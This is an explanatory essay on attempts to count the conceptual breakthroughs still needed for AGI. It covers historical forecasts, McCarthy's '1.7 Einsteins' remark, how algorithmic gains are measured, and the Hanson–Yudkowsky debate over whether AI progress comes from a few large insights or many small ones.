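# How many conceptual breakthroughs stand between today's AI and AGI: attempts to count them

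## The question and its origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and people who forecast its arrival disagree about what is missing. Some expect larger versions of existing systems to reach AGI. Others think it requires one or more new ideas, and a few have tried to count them. Estimates range from none to a great many, with some people saying one or two. Some researchers think the question has no good answer.

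### The basic terms

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers run it on a huge number of examples or practice tasks and gradually change the numbers so that its outputs improve. Both training and use take computing power, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power and data, without new methods. It has been dependable enough that researchers speak of scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as the computing power and data used to train it increase. In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years.

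An insight is an advance in understanding that lets a system do more with the same computing power and data. A breakthrough is a large insight, roughly the size of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most large language models have used since. A gap is an ability that people have and current AI lacks. Gaps are much easier to list than insights, but the two don't match one to one. Scaling may close one gap without any new insight, while another may need several.

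The number of breakthroughs needed depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If an AI couldn't keep learning from experience the way a new employee does over the first year in a job, companies might still get most of their valuable work out of it by retraining it often and letting it keep good notes. In that case, reaching AGI under RAND's definition would not require a breakthrough in this kind of learning. If AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, however, it has to match them at learning on the job, and the workaround may not be good enough. The economic definition can also be the more demanding one, since a lot of valuable work is physical and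 would require whatever advances robotics still lacks.

Dates are just as sensitive. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They explain that the later milestone takes economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be the whole story. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a group that models AI progress, the second question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, and it is hard to see how a machine that beats people at every task would leave an occupation that nobody could automate. Some of the 69 years probably comes from the way the survey put the question. (The 2047 figure had itself been 2060 a year earlier.)

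### Why anyone would count ideas

One of the oldest ways to forecast AGI takes little account of conceptual breakthroughs. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain does, then extends the trend in computer hardware to find the year when computers will match it. The AI Futures Project traces the method to three people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

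All of these forecasts assume that the software will be ready at about the same time as the hardware. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, computers can pass the brain's estimated power without AGI following, so the extrapolated date is too early. The date can also be too late, because a good enough insight would reduce the computing power that AGI needs and might make it possible on machines well below that threshold.

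Later versions of the method account for new ideas. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, then added a forecast of algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given performance as methods improve. Cotra converted that progress into an equivalent amount of extra computing power and arrived at a median estimate of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. This treats ideas as a steady flow added to the hardware trend, which is reasonable if the missing ideas are many and small. It works poorly if progress depends on a single large idea, because average improvements may never add up to that idea. People have long disputed which case is closer to the truth, most fully in the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

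The AI Futures Project still defends extrapolation. It considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, at least compared with what most of the forecasters' contemporaries would have said. But Moravec's first predicted date has passed, and Kurzweil's and Legg's have not yet arrived, so this assessment partly assumes that AGI is close.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, also doubts claims about what current methods can't do, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another in the past decade. He makes a partial exception for two: learning continually while in use, and learning from as little data as people need. But he thinks even these may not have to be solved first. If scaled-up versions of current systems can automate most AI research, they could speed up the search for whatever is missing. On that view, AGI could require a fairly large number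 of further insights without humans having to find any of them.

### From Dartmouth to 1.7 Einsteins

The belief that AI lacks ideas more than computing power is as old as the field's name. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* to seek support for the workshop usually considered the start of the field. They accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain. Yet they argued that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

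Several of the founders of AI seem to have thought the missing knowledge would be found soon. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found Herbert Simon predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky writing in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would then take many times more money, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton only a small percentage more. In present-day terms, Good expected one hard insight followed by scaling. Good guessed a date of 1978, and by 1970 had revised it to about 1994, give or take ten years.

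Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, was more careful. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of parts would perform each function together and no single part would have an easily described job. Designing it might take "very penetrating insights". He thought the hardware to build it would probably be available if somebody solved the theoretical problem within a few years.

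Shannon's description of what was missing holds up well. Functions in a modern neural network are spread over many units in much the way he had in mind. His description was a weaker guide to what would happen next. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two from research that simulated networks of neurons, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He noted that the simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons. The networks that eventually learned to translate well were far larger, and Shannon had underrated how much hardware the missing idea would need.

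By the early 1970s the optimism had mostly gone. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, also in Muehlhauser's history, 42% expected adult human-level machines to be more than 50 years away. In his 1973 memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, had no doubt that machines would one day do any intellectual task a person can. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to draw up a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given time. He thought theory was moving slowly, though no more slowly than genetics had before the discovery about DNA.

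This led to a remark by McCarthy that people still quote. The earliest printed version Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article. McCarthy said AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years".

The numbers vary between sources. Markoff's (2011) obituary of McCarthy in the *New York Times* gives "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. McCarthy may well have said it more than once with different figures. The 1977 wording is the safest to quote, because Muehlhauser ties it to a dated article, but its exact figures are unreliable.

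It was a joke, but it is also a fairly complete forecast. The Einsteins stand for new understanding, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, stands for engineering on a huge scale. The Einsteins come first because the project could begin only once physicists had worked out that a chain reaction was possible. The upper end of the range of years is a hundred times the lower, as one should expect from someone who thinks he knows roughly how much insight is missing but has no idea of the arrival rate, the average number of insights of that size that researchers find in a year. The unit is also vague. Einstein had several of the largest ideas in twentieth-century physics, so 1.7 Einsteins might be one idea or ten.

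McCarthy held this view for the rest of his career. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the question of whether human-level AI would ever come, because science had solved plenty of difficult problems before. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict the date. He also reported that a minority thought existing kinds of programs would be enough if people wrote many more of them and gave them vast stores of facts. The view that no new ideas are needed is therefore older than the present enthusiasm for scaling, and it originally relied on a quite different technology.

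His own view of hardware was at the opposite extreme. He wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. Nobody has shown that a human-level program for a 1977 computer is impossible. But progress since 2007 has come with vast increases in computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only ideas were missing.

### Old lists and present abilities

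The same 2007 article shows how quickly a list of missing abilities can go out of date. McCarthy wrote that Go programs were very bad players and that no program understood language well enough to learn much by reading. People divide a Go position into smaller ones, analyse each, and then work out how they interact, and he thought the programs played badly because they lacked this mechanism. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had trained neural networks on an enormous number of positions and combined them with search, without programming in the mechanism McCarthy thought was needed.

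Any older list needs checking against what AI can do in late 2026. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. AI has also solved open problems in mathematics, so a list that still includes "original mathematical discovery" is out of date. Other entries may still be valid. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project at the end of 2025, saw some progress on continual learning and on learning from little data, but acknowledged that this progress might be only a small fraction of the way to human level.

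### Four ways to count

One way to count the remaining breakthroughs is to list the problems AI research has not solved and judge how many separate ideas they require. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy made an early attempt to describe the tasks that remained whatever method researchers chose. Another way is to draw on research into the human mind and count the discoveries that a working mind seems to depend on. *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI*, an entry in the personal wiki Issawiki, suggests doing this with *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. A third is to count the advances the field has already made and estimate what share of the total they represent, as a research organisation called the Median Group did in building its model of timelines. A fourth is to ask experts such as Demis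 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose estimate is one or two.

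## What counts as one missing insight

Each of these methods needs a unit to count. The definition of an insight given earlier is close to the one the Median Group used. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defines an insight more broadly as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is his example. Insights are hard to count because, as he also notes, discoveries all differ from one another and it is difficult to find a common measure for them.

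Language model researchers have since developed a partial common measure of advances, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with 1/f of the computing power, its gain is f. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the transformer's gain over the design it replaced is 352 at the scale of 2023 training runs. By that estimate, training the old design with 1.3 × 10²² operations would give the same performance as training a transformer with about 3.7 × 10¹⁹.

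The measure is narrow. It compares how well models predict text after training, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it misses methods that make a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it. An insight that let a model keep learning after its release might barely affect the measure.

### Computing power, engineering and gaps

If two systems have similar ability but one took far less computing power to train, that is good evidence of better methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better, yet its training took 2.8 million hours of chip time on weaker chips, against 30.8 million for Llama. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, not all of the saving came from insight. *A Review of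 DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) classes two of the company's methods as engineering: a schedule that keeps many chips busy at once, and a way of training with less precise numbers.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, draw a similar distinction between "grind" and insight. Grind is hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video games, for example, involve a lot of creative work, yet their announced release dates are rarely wildly wrong. Insight is harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when anyone would prove it. Mathematicians knew what they were trying to prove, but nobody has a comparable statement of the insights AI is missing, and a list of gaps doesn't provide one.

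Distinguishing engineering from insight is harder than it looks. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Barnett marked 13 of the innovations as mathematically equivalent to the methods they replaced. These 13 seem like engineering, because they give developers the same model as before, but sooner or with more chips working together.

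Mathematical equivalence can't be the whole test, though, because it would exclude backpropagation, which gives the same answers as a far slower method but underlies nearly all of modern AI. A better test is whether a method reduces the number of arithmetic operations. Backpropagation reduces that number enormously, so it counts as an insight. FlashAttention, one of Barnett's 13, saves time and energy but leaves the number unchanged, so it counts as engineering.

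### Four hard cases

To train a network, engineers need to know how a small change to each of its adjustable numbers would affect its errors. The obvious method is to change the numbers one at a time and run the network after each change. With n numbers, that takes n + 1 runs, so a network with a million numbers would need 1,000,001. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the error and finds the effects of all n numbers together. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe's observation that this usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation in total as a single run.

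Several people discovered backpropagation independently. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the first explicit, efficient version to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) says Linnainmaa wanted to estimate rounding errors, and calls the wider family of techniques perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in science. Paul Werbos discussed the method's use in neural networks in 1974 and described an application in 1981. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) adds Bryson and Ho in 1969, Speelpenning in 1980 and Parker in 1985. The method became famous only with a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

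Backpropagation should count once, because rediscovering an idea doesn't let a system do anything new. Its date is less clear, and forecasters need dates to estimate how often insights arrive. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) credits an innovation to the earliest paper introducing it that can be found by following citations back from later work. This rule is workable, but it counts Linnainmaa's thesis only if some later author happened to cite it.

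In 1980, a list of the insights needed to train large networks would have included one that had been published ten years earlier. Some of the insights AI lacks today may likewise already be published in another field. It seems right to count such an idea as missing until somebody applies it to AI, because no AI system benefits from it before then.

The transformer raises a different problem, because much of it was old. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The LSTM, then the usual design for language, read a passage one word at a time and carried a running memory forward, so training had to go through the words in order. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on whichever other words are relevant, to a translation network in 2014. By 2016 other researchers had networks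 that used attention to relate the words of a passage to one another. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the word-by-word reading and kept the attention, so they could train on all the words of a passage in parallel. Barnett estimates that all the paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips.

A combination of known parts has to count as one insight, however many parts went into it, when it produces a gain that the parts had not produced separately. Otherwise the count would exclude the transformer, which combined known parts and is the field's usual example of a breakthrough.

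The same rule applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published details of its own, R1, in January 2025. *The case for AGI by 2030* lists the ingredients as a pretrained base model, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to reason, and more computing power while it answers. None of these was new. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* explains that even DeepSeek's training algorithm was an improved version of a widely used one. Yet Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On that estimate, reasoning models were one fairly large insight. They use much more computing power for each answer, so their net gain is smaller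 and depends on how many questions people ask them.

Scaling laws fit the definition least well. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues reported that neural networks improved predictably with larger training runs. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, described this relationship in detail for language models and advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on a bigger model. Under its formula, a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected that advice. The paper, usually cited as Chinchilla after its model, found that model size and data should grow equally, about tenfold each for the same hundredfold increase in computing power.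 Later researchers attributed the discrepancy partly to the small models in the earlier study.

Chinchilla counts as an insight under any reading of the definition, because developers who followed it got more from the same computing power. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7 times for 2023 training runs. The 2020 paper is harder to classify. Its main lesson was that more computing power would keep improving models, which gave companies a reason to buy more and only secondarily a way to make better use of what they had. A strict count would leave out that lesson, though it may have changed the field more than Chinchilla did. Leaving it out is acceptable if the aim is to count the ideas still needed. The 2020 finding reduced that number by showing that scale could close gaps that had seemed to need new ideas.

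### How big an idea has to be

In a *Forbes* profile by Richard Nieva, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and probably no big one. Someone who counts only ideas as large as the transformer would record this opinion as zero breakthroughs, while someone with a lower threshold would record many. The Median Group also had to set a threshold when it decided which past discoveries were important enough to list.

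For language models from 2012 to 2023, the number of insights depends heavily on the threshold. Of the ideas for which Gundlach and colleagues give separate estimates, only the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of ten or more. Lowering the threshold to a factor of 1.4 adds five others: Chinchilla; mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each word; pre-normalisation, which rescales the numbers before each step instead of after it; the Adam family of rules for adjusting a network during training; and rotary encoding, which marks each word's position.

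If an insight has no minimum size, the count can include everything that the developers of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 adopted. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 28 date from 2023 or earlier. Adding mixture of experts and pre-normalisation to those 28 makes 30.

| Threshold | Ideas that pass, 2012–2023 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10× or more | Transformer (352×) | 1 |
| Gain of 1.4× or more | The transformer, Chinchilla (3.7×), mixture of experts (up to 2×), pre-normalisation (1.87×), Adam family (1.67×), rotary encoding (1.44×) | 6 |
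| Any size | Barnett's 28, plus mixture of experts and pre-normalisation | 30 |

None of these totals is the correct one, and each could change. The highest would fall to 17 without the 13 mathematically equivalent methods. The middle one would rise to eight if it included better data and better ways of splitting text into units. Gundlach and colleagues left those two out of their main totals because the estimates were too uncertain.

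The middle total could also fall, because the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements in a modern transformer, including pre-normalisation and rotary encoding. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33, or 2.7 by another method. If the four count as a package, the middle total is five using the 2.7 figure and four using 1.33.

Even the transformer's place in the top row depends on scale. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer directly with the LSTM at two performance levels. At the easier level, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, which would leave the top row empty. At the harder level it was 29 times as efficient, and they estimate 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs. A size threshold therefore means little unless it is set for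 a particular amount of computing power.

### Whether every route needs it

"The number of insights needed" could mean at least three things. Suppose there are two ways to reach AGI. One extends today's language models and requires two insights: how to learn continually and how to learn from little data. The other trains a system from scratch in simulated worlds and requires three: how to learn continually, how to form abstract concepts from raw experience, and how to plan far ahead.

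There are four open questions, but the shorter route to AGI requires answering only two of them. Only one, continual learning, is necessary whichever route researchers choose. Adding up all the field's unsolved problems therefore gives a larger number than AGI requires. The count for the shortest route is usually a better guide to how far away AGI is, though researchers could complete the longer route first if its insights were easier to find.

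The odds also depend on whether there are alternative routes to AGI. Suppose two insights each have an independent 50% chance of being found within twenty years. The chance of having what AGI needs by then is 25% if it needs both and 75% if either is enough. Armstrong and Sotala say more generally that having several insights that could each lead to AI would ease the problem of predicting any one of them, but that a forecaster needs good grounds for assuming there are several.

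More computing power can also substitute for some ideas, which are then necessary only when computing power is limited. If the transformer is worth a factor of 352 in computing power, developers without it could in principle reach the same performance by using 352 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, developers would need a little over four years to make up for not having the transformer.

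Some ideas may be necessary in a stricter sense. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the required level, no amount of computing power will make up the difference, and the new idea's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI needs a breakthrough is about whether current methods will stop improving before they reach AGI.

### Where the count starts and ends

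A count also depends on the target, as RAND's economic definition of AGI showed. Under the most lenient definitions, the count is zero. On a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, Altman proposed agreeing that AGI had already gone by and moving on to superintelligence. In a TED talk, Yudkowsky estimated "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", but his target was something smarter than humanity. That may need more ideas than AGI, so his estimate can't be compared directly with estimates for AGI.

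The starting point is less obvious, because an insight that outsiders consider missing may already exist in a laboratory that has not announced it. Barnett worked from models whose developers had published their methods, and warns that this misses innovations inside closed companies.

### The hindsight objection

Perhaps nobody can tell how important an insight is until long after someone has it. Linnainmaa's method was published sixteen years before it became famous among neural network researchers. The transformer would have looked much less impressive to someone who tested it only on small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook such ideas, some of which might even make small models worse while improving large ones. If experts can misjudge an existing idea, it is hard to see how they could count ideas that nobody has had.

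The usual reply to the complaint that the question is meaningless is to state a reference size for one insight, as Yudkowsky did with the transformer. This is a good reply, because a forecaster can then say roughly how much progress is missing without knowing what the ideas will be. Other people can disagree with the number while meaning the same thing by it, and can check it afterwards.

The transformer is a poor unit of measure, however, because researchers disagree about how much it contributed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) credit it with about 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72% of the gains they could account for up to 2023. Forecasters would be clearer if they named a factor and a scale, for instance "ideas that each cut the computing power needed for today's largest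 training runs at least tenfold". Even that may not work for insights that give a system a wholly new ability, and forecasters would have to name the ability instead.

A reference size does nothing to show that the number itself is right. Yudkowsky called his own a "wild guess".

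## A few large ideas or many small ones

Counting missing insights is useful only if a few of them matter a great deal. Suppose AGI needs methods 1,000 times as efficient as today's. Three insights that each improve efficiency tenfold would be enough, and so would about a hundred improvements of 7% each. If there are three large insights, a forecaster should ask what they are and how long each might take. But no single improvement matters much if there are a hundred, and it then makes more sense to measure how fast methods improve each year and extend the trend.

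Robin Hanson calls missing knowledge "chunky" if a few large insights hold most of its value. He and Yudkowsky argued on and off from 1998 to 2011 about how chunky the knowledge missing from AI was, usually while debating whether one AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought the answer to that larger question depended mainly on how many large insights remained and how powerful they were.

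### One short page

In 1998 Hanson argued on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, somebody should be able to write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly false, he concluded that the field relied on many little insights that took years to learn. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that the main idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. He then summarized several big insights in AI in one sentence each. For neural networks, the insight was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.

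Yudkowsky was right that a short idea can be slow to learn. But he also described relativity as a big insight into a structure made of many small insights and a few larger ones. Whether relativity counts as one insight or hundreds depends on how much of that structure the learner already knows.

The argument resumed ten years later over a remark by Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher. Schank (2008), in *AI?*, recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. He no longer believed it, partly because the field had barely come closer. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, said this was the usual opinion among the field's old-timers. They thought AI needed many small innovations, and they had a rough sense of how many and how fast researchers found them. People who looked for big innovations, he said, mostly proposed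 the same old ideas.

Yudkowsky replied that Schank could not know how long the best solution would take without knowing what it was. He argued that someone who doesn't understand a problem should give a wider range of dates, extending both earlier and later. His examples of real progress were Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, though he considered them far from sufficient. He also revised McCarthy's joke, replacing the fraction of a Manhattan Project with 1.5 Maxwells and 0.2 Faradays because such a large staff would be a security risk.

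The advice about ignorance is sound, but it applies to Yudkowsky too. If nobody knows what is missing, nobody has much reason to be confident that it consists of a few large ideas. The old-timers at least had some evidence from the innovations they had seen, although its weakness was that those innovations arrived on very slow computers.

### Twenty doublings

In a December 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular features). An AI's general way of learning would be architecture, while a single fact or skill would be content. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, developers can share and sell that content, and the industry advances more or less together. One project could get far ahead only if architecture mattered enormously and the project found one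 architectural insight after another.

Hanson gave the example of twenty deep insights, each of which makes the system twice as effective, and so just able to find the next one. Together they make it about a million (2²⁰) times as effective. Hanson thought a factor of a million would still be "nowhere near enough", presumably because a small project starts so far behind the combined abilities of everyone else. It would need many more insights, or much more powerful ones. In their live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky suggested that about ten insights might separate AI from superhuman ability, and that perhaps only one or two of them would be important. Each of the ten would have to quadruple the system's effectiveness to reach even the factor of a million that Hanson considered too small.

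Hanson's calculation is about one project overtaking the world, a much harder target than AGI. If every company learned of each of the twenty insights soon after its discovery, AI could become a million times as effective without any one company getting far ahead. One can therefore agree with Hanson that no project will take over the world from a basement and still think AGI is two large insights away.

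In his reply the next day, Yudkowsky described exhausting himself on a walk by asking why he believed that so much of the AI problem would reduce to large insights. He also objected to Hanson's habit of modelling future AIs as sealed boxes that resembled people but cost less. He argued that more minds can't substitute for better ones, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

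### People and chimpanzees

The best-known argument on Yudkowsky's side compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human. Chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA but cannot understand anything like 95% of what we can. A modest change in brain design therefore seems to have had an enormous effect on what the brain could do. Yudkowsky also thought humans must be near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a technological civilisation. He wrote that if a smaller modification of a chimpanzee had been enough to build one, the debate would have taken place at that lower level of intelligence. He concluded that much greater intelligence than ours should be possible, and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best ideas because it is a very poor designer.

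*Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) attributes the same facts to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but culture does little for a species until there is enough for discoveries to accumulate. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Once people had crossed that threshold, chimpanzees couldn't copy or complement them well enough to benefit. On this account, our ancestors needed no big architectural advantage.

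Yudkowsky's own account of human evolution makes the comparison hard to use for counting breakthroughs. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he credited a series of improvements, each of which made the next more likely. He guessed that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, then to language, politics and growing pressure to outwit rivals, but admitted that the fossil record hardly shows what happened in what order. If he was right, the improvements had a huge combined effect, but nobody knows whether there were a few of them or hundreds.

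Another, simpler explanation is size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the human brain as largely a scaled-up primate brain. The fact that four chimpanzees don't equal one human shows that several small brains can't replace a big one, but it doesn't rule out that a chimpanzee's brain would be better if it were four times as large. Modern language models make this explanation harder to dismiss than it was in 2008. They gained many abilities as developers enlarged them without changing the basic design much, and they learned much of what they know from human writing, which is culture in Hanson's sense. This doesn't prove what happened to our ancestors, but it shows that a jump in ability doesn't have to come from a new architecture.

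### Yudkowsky's other reasons

At the live debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said the shift probably meant little, because contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. In his summary, he listed and answered five other reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful undiscovered insights.

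People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, as if a single general factor lay behind them all. Hanson offered several more ordinary explanations. People tend to have children with partners of similar ability, skill at one task can help with another, and an overall feature of brain chemistry might affect every task. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack.

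Yudkowsky also pointed to the many known errors in human reasoning, which suggest that a better design is possible. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it is unclear how much these errors hurt people in ordinary decisions. Cheaper computing would make future minds more reliable without any architectural insight. This is a good answer to the claim that our errors are evidence of a missing idea, but a weaker one to the broader claim that the brain is far from the best possible design, which could be true whether or not the errors do much harm.

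Chimpanzees came up again because they can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson noted that people with low IQs can't do the most demanding jobs either, and nobody thinks they have a different architecture. He thought chimpanzees were intelligent enough for many simpler jobs but didn't do them because, like nearly all animals, they had never been domesticated and refused to take orders.

Yudkowsky's examples also included science, an invention that sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that science needed enough people communicating with one another, that others had probably tried something similar earlier on too small a scale, and that it required no change to the brain. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, since an idea can be powerful without being architectural in Hanson's sense. But Hanson's point about scale is good, and it also applies to the transformer.

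Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that researchers who aimed directly at AGI concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that these researchers were a small group, that most AI researchers worked on small insights, and that academic careers discouraged the big team projects that would combine a lot of content. The research choices of a few specialists are poor evidence for either view.

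### Hanson's case for small innovations

Hanson's main argument came from economics. According to Hanson, research attributes most of the value of innovation to many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so a single idea that improved all of it would be extraordinary.

Small innovations are more common, but they do not necessarily matter more. In 1998 Yudkowsky had cited a theory by the geneticist Allen Orr, in which a species adapts through a few major mutations and many minor ones, with the number rising rapidly as the size falls. If innovations half as large are twice as common, every size contributes the same total. Small ones contribute most if they are more common than that, and large ones do if they are less common. Hanson's argument therefore depends on how much more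 common smaller innovations are in AI, and nobody had those figures in 2011.

Hanson also argued from human history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry did not immediately raise the population that could be supported, but each made that population grow faster. He inferred that each change had mainly improved the spread of innovations. Yudkowsky thought population was the wrong thing to measure. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much thought. He considered farming important because it led to trade and debt records, which led to writing, and because it let some people spend their lives on one subject.

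Two of Hanson's other reasons relied on the experience of AI researchers. Older researchers told him that proposed new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of older concepts. That may be true, but rearrangements can be very valuable, and the transformer was one. The other reason was the experience of Doug Lenat, who had written Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired that could improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded from it that AI lacked knowledge more than architecture, and began Cyc, a huge collection of hand-written facts. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn fast and might have the wrong content or format. Lenat was right that an AI needs to know an enormous amount but wrong about how it would acquire that knowledge, since language models learn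 it from text through a general method.

Finally, Hanson observed that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that the biggest recent ones combined many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. This was the best of his five reasons. Yudkowsky had estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, but AI developers have since spent immense sums on computing power.

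### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, some readers of the debate scored it. The most detailed scoring put Hanson slightly ahead. He had expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread easily between competitors, and had taken computing power more seriously than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, and the evidence also favoured his view that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer.

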